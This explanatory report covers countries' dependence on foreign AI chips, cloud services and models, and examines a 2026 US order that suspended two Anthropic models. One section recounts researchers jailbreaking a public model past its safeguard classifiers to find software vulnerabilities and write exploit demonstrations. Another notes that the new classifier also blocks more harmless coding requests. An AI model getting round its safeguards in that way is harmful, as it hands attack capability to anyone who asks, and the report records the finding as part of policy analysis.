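# Reliance on foreign AI compute and models: whether to limit it, and how countries could share and check information about AI incidents

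## What countries and firms get from abroad, and who can cut it off

Most countries and firms that use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) get it from abroad. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The two countries also hold most of the world's compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Developers need compute to train a model and then to run it to answer requests, which is called inference. A hospital in Portugal or a bank in Indonesia rarely helps train a model. It buys inference over the internet from a foreign company, often without knowing which country the machines are in.

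Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call the United States and China "producer states" and everyone else "dependent states", though producer states also buy from abroad. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the American position as "asymmetric interdependence", because the country has many of the leading design, software and cloud companies but relies heavily on Asia for fabrication, memory and packaging. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, examined the whole chain from minerals to applications and concluded that almost no country could control all of it.

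### The chain from chips to answers

Factories use machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers and turn the wafers into chips. Packaging then joins logic and memory into an accelerator, the kind of chip that AI runs on. Operators install thousands of accelerators in data centres. Cloud companies rent them out, and developers train models on them. Training produces a file of weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model.

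A supplier at any link in the supply chain can decline to sell. Its home government can forbid the sale, usually through an export control, a law that requires a government licence to supply a good, technology or service to a foreign person or country. From the data centre onwards, the government of the country where the data centre is located can also cut off access. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered market shares for most of the links as of July 2026, and the table lists them alongside the parties who could cut off each link.

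| Link | Who supplies it | Who can stop it | Effect on a user already supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML of the Netherlands (100%) | ASML, the Dutch government | Existing chip factories keep running |
| Advanced chips | Factories in Taiwan (92%); one firm sells 86% of AI accelerators | The designer, the factory, their home governments | Installed chips keep working, but no more arrive |
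| Data centres | Cloud companies, telecoms firms, states | The operator, its home government, the government where the building stands | Everything in the building can stop |
| Cloud services | Three American companies (63%) | The same parties as for data centres | Rented machines stop, with whatever runs on them |
| Hosted models | About a dozen suppliers, the largest with 19% of usage | The developer, its home government, the cloud company that runs the model | Access ends at once |
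| Downloaded open-weight models | Developers such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Moonshot AI | Nobody, once the copy exists | The copy runs for as long as the user has compute |

Akimitsu also scores each link on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares every supplier's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and American competition agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Usage of frontier models scores roughly 1,150, an estimate based on data from a single routing platform, and cloud services score 1,410. Scores are much higher for the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator (4,174), advanced packaging (8,100) and the chip-printing machines (10,000).

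The hospital buys its model in the least concentrated market in the supply chain, so it can switch between firms. But model-making has become more concentrated by country. Akimitsu's index, scored by the developers' nationality, rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first part of 2026. Switching from one American developer to another protects a customer against a bankruptcy or a price rise, but not against a US government order to cut off access.

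Cutting off supplies higher up the chain, such as chips and the equipment to make them, takes longer to do harm. The United States tightened its controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China from October 2022, but Chinese firms went on using the chips they already had. Woodward and Rogoyski trace how the controls then spread. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also gave eighteen close allies preferential access and capped the computing power that most other countries could import. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but the laws that had authorised it stayed in force.

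Producer states face this kind of pressure too. China makes about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips. It began requiring export licenses for gallium in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu argues that the danger in such cases is losing the input altogether, because when an input makes up a tiny share of a product's cost, a higher price for it barely changes that cost.

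Two governments can have legal authority over the same data centre. The country where it is located has authority under the territorial principle, and the operating company's home country has authority under the nationality principle. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States to see how often these are different countries. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the total investment value, which the study used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of the projects and 5 percent by value, which the researchers think is probably an undercount.

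These figures are uncertain because data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. The American share may well be higher. Richardson and colleagues also point out that a legal claim does not amount to control, which depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates. Still, the finding matters because a foreign government may be able to give orders to the operator of a data centre at home. Such an order can affect machines that are already running, whereas a chip embargo affects only future deliveries.

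Cloud companies can also cut off access to AI. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they train and run their models on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a running estimate by a research group that tracks compute. A customer of such a developer therefore relies on at least two firms. Many countries also cannot rent AI chips on their own soil. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported a count of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, linked data centres), of which 132 had AI accelerators. Those 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the equipment for training.

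### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and users reach it over a network while the provider keeps the weights. The provider can end access by closing an account or blocking a region, and the customer has no technical way to prevent this. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a customer usually has no contractual remedy when a government orders the withdrawal, because the provider is obeying the law.

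An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes, so that anyone with enough compute can run it. Once a hospital has downloaded the weights, it can run the model on its own machines without sending requests outside, and the developer cannot recall the copy. A government can outlaw further downloads or forbid its citizens to use the model, but it cannot remotely shut down copies on other people's machines.

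The most obvious limit on that protection is hardware. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the vast majority of nations and organisations cannot train or host frontier models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). At one byte each, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes, the memory of 35 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. Smaller models fit on a single machine but can do less. A hospital that rents foreign cloud machines to run its copy of a model again depends on a foreign company and that company's home government.

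A downloaded copy also stays as it was on the day of the download. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that producers may withhold future generations of models. They advise states to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained, and to maintain the capacity to run them, instead of relying on a download site that a government could close.

### How much the two producers hold

The most often quoted figure is that the United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. It comes from *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index first published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the index for the claim that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries, but CNAS's wording since an August update is "virtually all".

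CNAS's 90 percent figure comes from Epoch AI data for May 2025, which put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15 percent in China. The dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity, though Epoch AI considered the overall distribution broadly representative, and it has since been retired. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records and domestic production that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimates measure different things, but both put more than four-fifths of the total in the United States and China, with the US share five to seven times China's.

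Model-making is much more evenly split. In Akimitsu's sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models, American ones released 68, and the rest of the world released 17. A country that wants an alternative to American models can find one in China, often with open weights. Alternatives to American chips are much harder to find. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main hope for a rival to Nvidia, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

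### Cutting off and watching

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, is the standard account of how states can exploit their position in global networks. These networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can do two things. It can cut others off from the network, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect, or monitor what passes through, which it calls the panopticon effect. Farrell and Newman's examples were financial messaging and internet infrastructure. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the same analysis to AI, where the hub is a few products and the cloud services that run them.

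A recent example of the chokepoint effect is the American licence order of June 2026, which led the developer Anthropic to switch off two of its models for all users worldwide.

The best example of the panopticon effect is an American statute of 2018, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act. According to Chatham House, American authorities can use it to compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data, wherever the data is stored. If a Canadian hospital sends patient notes to an American company's model, American authorities can demand them from the company even if it stores them in Toronto. The Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that such foreign legal claims put the country's data sovereignty at risk. Richardson and colleagues list China alongside the United States among the states that can compel their companies to produce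 data regardless of where it is stored.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits foreign access to data less well than it fits the chokepoint. The CLOUD Act supports demands for data that a company holds, which is much less than a standing view of all traffic. But a customer may never learn that a foreign authority has read its records, whereas it would notice a cutoff in supply at once.

### What dependence means

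Dependence here means the harm a state or firm would suffer if a foreign supply ended, given how quickly it could replace that supply. Spending and market share can be misleading measures of it. Dependence is roughly *h* × *T*, where *h* is the average harm per day without the supply and *T* is the number of days until a replacement works. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists the factors that affect *T*: the cost of switching, the time needed to qualify a new supplier, existing stocks, and the time needed to build new capacity.

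Suppose two hospitals each pay the same American developer $1 million a year for a hosted model. The first uses it to pick out urgent emergency scans for radiologists to read first. Its software works only with that model, and getting a substitute approved would take 90 days. Until then, the hospital would have to hire extra radiologists and send patients elsewhere, at a cost of $40,000 a day. The second hospital uses the model to draft discharge letters. Doctors could write these themselves, at a cost of $4,000 a day in lost time, and the hospital has already tested an open-weight model on its own server that could take over in three days. If the developer cut off access, the first hospital would lose $3.6 million and the second $12,000. Although they pay the same for the model, the first is 300 times as dependent on it by this measure, because each day without the model costs it 10 times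 as much and a replacement takes 30 times as long.

The definition does not include the probability of a cut-off. That probability is the same for both hospitals because they have the same supplier under the same government. Calculating the expected loss requires multiplying by it separately.

Who cuts off access also matters. Suppose the second hospital had chosen another American developer's hosted model as its substitute. It would still need only three days to recover from the first developer's bankruptcy, but an American order covering both models would leave it with nothing to switch to. Constant daily harm is also a poor assumption for a chip embargo, which does almost no harm in the first week and more each year as machines wear out and competitors buy better ones.

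This raises three disputed questions. The first is whether countries and firms should limit their dependence on foreign AI, and if so, by how much. The second is whether agreements between governments to share information could give those without the evidence enough to monitor incidents in which a model causes harm or nearly does, in training or in use, since a foreign developer holds much of that evidence. The third is how anyone could check that a firm is keeping to a limit, or a government to an agreement.

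## The suspension of two American models in June 2026

The United States had restricted exports of AI chips for years, but it first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model on 12 June 2026, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). That day the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to keep two new models from all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The case is good evidence that a producer state can cut off a hosted model, but much weaker evidence about how often that will happen or how much harm it would do.

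### From release to return

Both models followed from Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), roughly 50 organisations had access at first, and on 2 June the company announced that it would expand that number to 200.

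On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 again went to a small group of partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5, the version for the general public, ran on the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal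 and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, puts the notice at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

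Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again and allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, but Fable remained unavailable. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The selected American organisations therefore regained Mythos four days before the controls ended for everyone else. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allied countries' cyber capabilities as "stunted" by the loss of access.

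### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made the government's case in public. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that, in his view, amounted to a working cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Sacks's account, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort.

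Some of this worry is reasonable, because Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with filters added, so a serious enough flaw in the filters would give that ability to anyone with an account.

Anthropic responded the same day that the weakness was small. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It argued that if the government recalled models over findings like this, no frontier developer could release anything.

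Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports follow-up tests on other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Based on these results, blocking foreigners' access to Fable did not deny them this particular ability, since they could get it from a Chinese company.

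Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in that result. But Spencer Fane also reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and Lutnick's first letter contained no technical findings. In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published, four members of Congress from both parties asked him whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested them all to the same standard.

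The two sides disagreed more about the facts than about the principle. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should have the power to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous. His company objected to the lack of a transparent statutory process for using such a power.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules. BIS can change those rules through a public procedure, which takes time. It can also inform a single company, in a confidential letter, that the company now needs a licence for certain exports. This "is informed" letter, as lawyers call it, takes effect at once and without public comment. BIS had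 already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign, but an Indian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa does, and so fell under the order. Rozenshtein pointed out that such a rule could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5.

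The weak step in the theory is its use of the word "release", because someone who uses a hosted model receives only answers, never the weights or the source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

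Commerce could defend its theory in at least two ways. It could point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers, and argue that access therefore slowly gives away the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of ordinary software that computers run, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

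Alternatively, Rozenshtein suggests that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use, say, equipment for cyberattacks. This argument is closer to the government's concern. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, including their harmless answers, so Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too poor for anything less than a complete ban to be enough.

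The order was also much wider than the regulation behind it. Lutnick cited a provision on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign person in the world, including institutions such as hospitals. Mayer Brown accepts that there was a factual basis for fearing military-intelligence use, but knows of no precedent for applying the provision so widely.

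No court has settled these legal questions. Legion, an American legal-software company with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order. Commerce can therefore still use the same legal theory.

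### The terms for lifting the order

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and compute for joint research.

Fable was slightly more restrictive when it returned after the suspension. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also rejects harmless requests more often during routine coding.

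Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's lawyers found no criteria in the letter for reimposing it, and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are secret, so customers abroad cannot tell whether Anthropic is close to breaching them. Those customers also have no standing in the arrangement if it does.

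### Review before release

On 2 June, shortly before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed the executive order that set up the American system for reviewing new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to select those partners. Mondaq notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, and that the final text has no criteria for choosing the partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

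Later that month, OpenAI had a new series of models, GPT-5.6, ready for general release. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI did not think this should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models. It is hard to know how much that influenced OpenAI. For everyone outside the chosen group, though, the request had the same effect as a licence requirement, because they could not use GPT-5.6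 until officials agreed to its release.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House announced that they had met the deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from left and right was calling for publication by September, and that the government had largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview.

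The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) analysed it in *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article on licensing, could not establish which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

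On 29 September Trump and executives of six American companies signed a separate accord on what he calls "super intelligence". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, check those controls internally, hire outside auditors and report to an independent committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they met officials on 3 December and agreed to have auditors by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. It may reduce the number of alarming discoveries that lead to emergency orders, but it does not limit the government's power to issue them.

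### An aberration or a precedent

There is a reasonable case for treating the June suspension as a one-off. The controls lasted 18 days and applied to two models that had been out for three days. Customers could go back to the models they had been using the week before.

The government and Anthropic had already clashed earlier in the year, when the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Both sides wanted a quick settlement, since a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry.

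Others see the suspension as part of a pattern in government policy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June executive order in effect set up compulsory preapproval, whatever its text, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, interprets the executive order and the directive as parts of a broader shift towards treating access to frontier models as a security matter.

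OpenAI also had to wait in the GPT-5.6 episode, though it was not part of the administration's feud with Anthropic, which suggests that the feud was not the only reason for the events of June. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticizes Trump's handling of AI, concedes that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. The motive for such actions therefore seems likely to outlast both the feud and Trump's presidency.

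But only the order against Anthropic took away a tool that customers were already using. Officials delayed GPT-5.6 before its general release. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that the United States will have a lasting say over when foreigners get new models, but only one case of a model already in use being suddenly withdrawn.

Published rules would make the risk easier to judge. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, and compares the secret framework with older controls on encryption. Those controls had public thresholds, such as key length in bits, so a company could work out its obligations even though the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A similar threshold for models would at least let a foreign bank see which future products the US government might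 hold back.

### Power, likelihood and cost

The June order showed that the power to cut off access to a hosted model exists in practice. A single letter to Anthropic made a hosted model unavailable worldwide in an evening. The order's legal basis was doubtful, but this made no difference during the 18-day suspension because Anthropic complied. The order did not affect chips, rented data centres, downloaded open-weight models or other companies' models.

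The suspension also did not test whether Washington would use access to put pressure on another country. The order applied to all foreigners alike, and the administration made no demands of any foreign government. The order also cut off American users, which gave the administration a strong reason to end it quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, which would make it much easier for Washington to keep in place.

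One withdrawal is far too few to estimate how likely another is, and the public may not know of every case because "is informed" letters are confidential. The June events do suggest that customers who rely on the newest models are most exposed. In both interventions, officials were worried about the hacking abilities of a model that was brand new or not yet on general release, and customers who had stayed on older models lost nothing.

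There is little evidence of how much harm the suspension did, mainly because hardly anyone could have built Fable into a critical system within three days. Legion came close to claiming that it had. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, its court filing called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", though a company asking a court for urgent relief has a strong incentive to describe it that way. An 18-day interruption can still be awkward for customers. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that it fell into a gap in typical contracts, which give customers credits for short outages and a right to terminate after long ones.

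Suspending a longer-established model would have had different effects. Suppose the government had withdrawn, for 18 days, the model that both hospitals in the previous section relied on. Each hospital's loss is its daily harm multiplied by the length of the suspension or the time it needs to replace the model, whichever is shorter. The first hospital needs 90 days to get a substitute approved, so it would lose $40,000 a day for 18 days, or $720,000. The second needs three days to switch and would lose $12,000 in total. If the model never came back, the second hospital's loss would be the same, but the first's would grow to $3.6 million. A suspension as short as the one in June would therefore show the full extent of the second hospital's dependence but only a fifth of the first's.

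## The case for limiting dependence on foreign AI

Few customers lost much in the June suspension. Within a day, though, French party leaders from Jordan Bardella on the far right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the far left were citing it as evidence that France must not rely on American technology, according to Mediafax's *Războiul IA a început deja*. At the G7 summit the following week, President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction but welcomed American officials' recognition of the dangers of frontier models, Newsday (2026) reported. He warned the other leaders about a United States that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to PoweredbyAI's *World leaders want American AI* (2026), a repost from TechCrunch. By December, according to KultureGeek's *IA : Emmanuel Macron veut réduire la dépendance de l'Europe envers Nvidia*, he wanted to depend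 on nobody, work with several companies, and always have a European option for the critical links in the chain.

Canada's government made its case before the suspension. When Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national AI strategy on 4 June, he said there was a risk that "AI could be weaponised against us", as payment systems and supply chains had been (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*). In October he announced up to C$1.6 billion for Cohere, a Toronto company that builds models for businesses and governments, and said, "We are not waiting for the future of AI to be decided somewhere else" (Global News, *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*).

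Silva (2026), in *Why "Made in Europe" Won't Fix AI's Deeper Problems*, reports that European cloud companies want governments to favour suppliers headquartered in Europe when they buy services. The companies call the alternative "sovereignty-washing", and became more worried about it after the European Commission gave a sovereign cloud contract to a Google joint venture. The French developer Mistral wants public bodies to "Buy European AI". These companies would profit from the rules they propose, which is a reason to check their argument but doesn't make it wrong.

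Most of these people are asking for investment and preference. An exposure limit goes further: it is a rule or target that caps how much of a function, a budget or a stock of compute may rest on one supplier or one country. The argument for such limits runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is becoming necessary to essential functions such as health care and defence.
2. Foreign governments and companies can withdraw access to it.
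3. Their promises not to do so are not fully credible.
4. Replacing the supply takes longer than the harm takes to arrive.
5. So states should cap dependence before a crisis.

### How necessary AI already is

Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI infrastructure is as essential as electricity or the internet, according to Mediafax. In its strategy, Canada promises to treat AI infrastructure as critical infrastructure on a par with energy and defence (Djuric, 2026, *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*).

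For now, heavy dependence on foreign AI is more a forecast than a present fact. By Carney's figures, only 12 percent of Canadian businesses use AI, and Canada's strategy aims for nearly two-thirds by 2034. Silva notes that only about 200 of almost 2,000 recorded uses of AI in European public administration involve generative AI, the kind that Anthropic and Mistral sell. One of those is the European Parliament's Archibot, which uses an Anthropic model to answer questions about the parliament's historical archive. If Archibot stopped working, people would have to search the archive another way.

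Cyber defence is a better example of why countries need advanced AI. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, argued at the G7 that democracies need free access to it to protect their critical infrastructure, according to 24 Канал's *Цей наказ Трампа налякав світ*. If attackers have a model that finds software flaws quickly, a power company without one may be unable to patch its systems in time.

This example also shows that much of the reaction to June confused losing a tool already in use with not getting a better one. Europeans mostly missed out on a better one. A cap can protect a hospital against losing the model it runs on, but it can't provide a model that Washington withholds. Making up for that would take a European model of similar ability, which is why the same leaders also want to build one.

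### Whether promises of access are credible

The June order showed that a government can withdraw a hosted model. There is still dispute over how far a customer can trust an assurance that it won't happen again.

Macron said that sharing Mythos more widely was in Washington's interest because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). If a cut-off costs American companies sales, their government has a reason to keep its promises, and foreigners have some reason to believe them. But the administration issued the June order despite that cost and kept the power to issue another. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allies access, though a later president could presumably drop a partner. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, concluded that the rules can change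 overnight and that sovereignty means being able to carry on when they do, according to Capital's *Miza crește la nivel european*.

Europe faced a similar dependence in satellite navigation. The American military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and for years deliberately degraded the civilian signal, limiting ordinary receivers to an accuracy of about 100 metres, until President Clinton ended the practice in May 2000. The United States had offered the civilian signal free worldwide since the 1980s and never cut Europe off. The European Commission still proposed a separate system, Galileo, in 1999, partly because a foreign military controlled GPS.

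The Pentagon objected to Galileo, and its deputy head, Paul Wolfowitz, raised concerns in a letter to European defence ministers in December 2001. The same month the French president, Jacques Chirac, warned that Europe risked becoming a vassal of the United States. (Philippe used much the same word about AI in June 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*.) European ministers approved Galileo's development in March 2002, and Europe and the United States settled their dispute over signals in 2004. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, 17 years after the Commission's proposal and after roughly €10 billion of public spending.

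The analogy supports the point about promises fairly well. European governments were dealing with a close ally whose assurances were probably sincere, but they still decided that these were not enough for a service that aircraft, ships and power grids would come to rely on. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not be able to degrade the civilian signal. It is hard to know whether Galileo influenced that decision. Removing the capability made the promise more believable than another declaration would have, because a president cannot use a feature that the satellites lack. The nearest equivalent in AI is a copy of the model's weights on the customer's own machines.

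In other ways AI is quite different:

- Washington earns nothing from foreign users of GPS, whereas American AI companies would lose revenue in a cut-off. This makes promises about AI somewhat more credible.
- It is hard to deny a satellite signal to one user without affecting the neighbours. A provider can close a single ministry's account, which makes a targeted cut-off of AI much easier.
- Most modern receivers use both systems at once. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, they carried on with GPS. Changing the model inside a hospital's software takes testing and sometimes a new approval.
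- A navigation signal from 2016 is still useful today, but a model from even two years ago is far behind.
- Europe could build its own satellites, but Macron admitted on 3 December that it is very difficult to make progress in AI without TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and Nvidia. Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA… sans cesser d'embaucher des juniors* (2026) carried the remark.

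An AI equivalent of Galileo would therefore cost much more than Galileo did and would never be finished. Macron's plan to keep Mistral at the frontier involves about €50 billion over five years and a gigawatt of computing capacity by the end of 2028, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026). GPS is good evidence that allies' promises have limits, but it only weakly supports building a rival in AI.

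### How long replacement takes

Paul Midy, a French member of parliament, compared AI with France's nuclear deterrent. He said that France decided to build a bomb in 1958 and that it took fifteen years and very large investments. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, found the parallel relevant, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*. France tested its first bomb in 1960, so the fifteen years can only refer to building the full force of aircraft, missiles and submarines.

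Even with that correction, the comparison is about how long it takes to build a frontier industry, whereas a user's dependence is a matter of how long that user needs to find something that works. In the earlier example, the hospital that sorts urgent scans would be in trouble for 90 days, while doctors at the other hospital could write their own discharge letters for the three days it takes to switch. The claim that replacement is slower than harm is therefore true of chips, software that needs a regulator's approval, and uses that only the very best models can handle, but false of much office work. This supports limits on particular functions rather than a single cap for a whole economy.

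### Why act before a crisis

A limit is worth having when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

*p* × *h* × (*T* − *T′*) > *c*

Here *p* is the yearly probability of a cut-off, *h* is the harm per day, *T* and *T′* are the days without a working model before and after the limit, and *c* is the yearly cost of complying.

Suppose a regulator required the first hospital to run at least a fifth of its scans through a model under domestic control. The hospital would then always have an approved substitute in use, and could move the other scans to it in three days. Permanently losing the American model would cost the hospital at most $120,000 instead of $3.6 million. If the second model cost $100,000 a year, the rule would pay for itself at a yearly risk of permanent loss of about 3 percent. For an 18-day suspension like the one in June, the rule would save only $600,000,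 so the yearly risk of a suspension would have to be about 17 percent for the rule to pay for itself. The rule would save nothing for the hospital that uses AI for discharge letters, because it can already switch in three days.

Nobody knows *p* precisely after one case, so the argument is strongest where *h* and *T* are so large that even a small *p* would justify limiting dependence.

The hospital could make this calculation itself, so a government needs further reasons to impose the limit. One is that the hospital may not bear all the harm from delayed treatment. Another is that a government order cutting off a model would affect all its customers on the same evening. They would all look for spare capacity at once, but a hospital that plans alone will tend to assume that its alternative has room.

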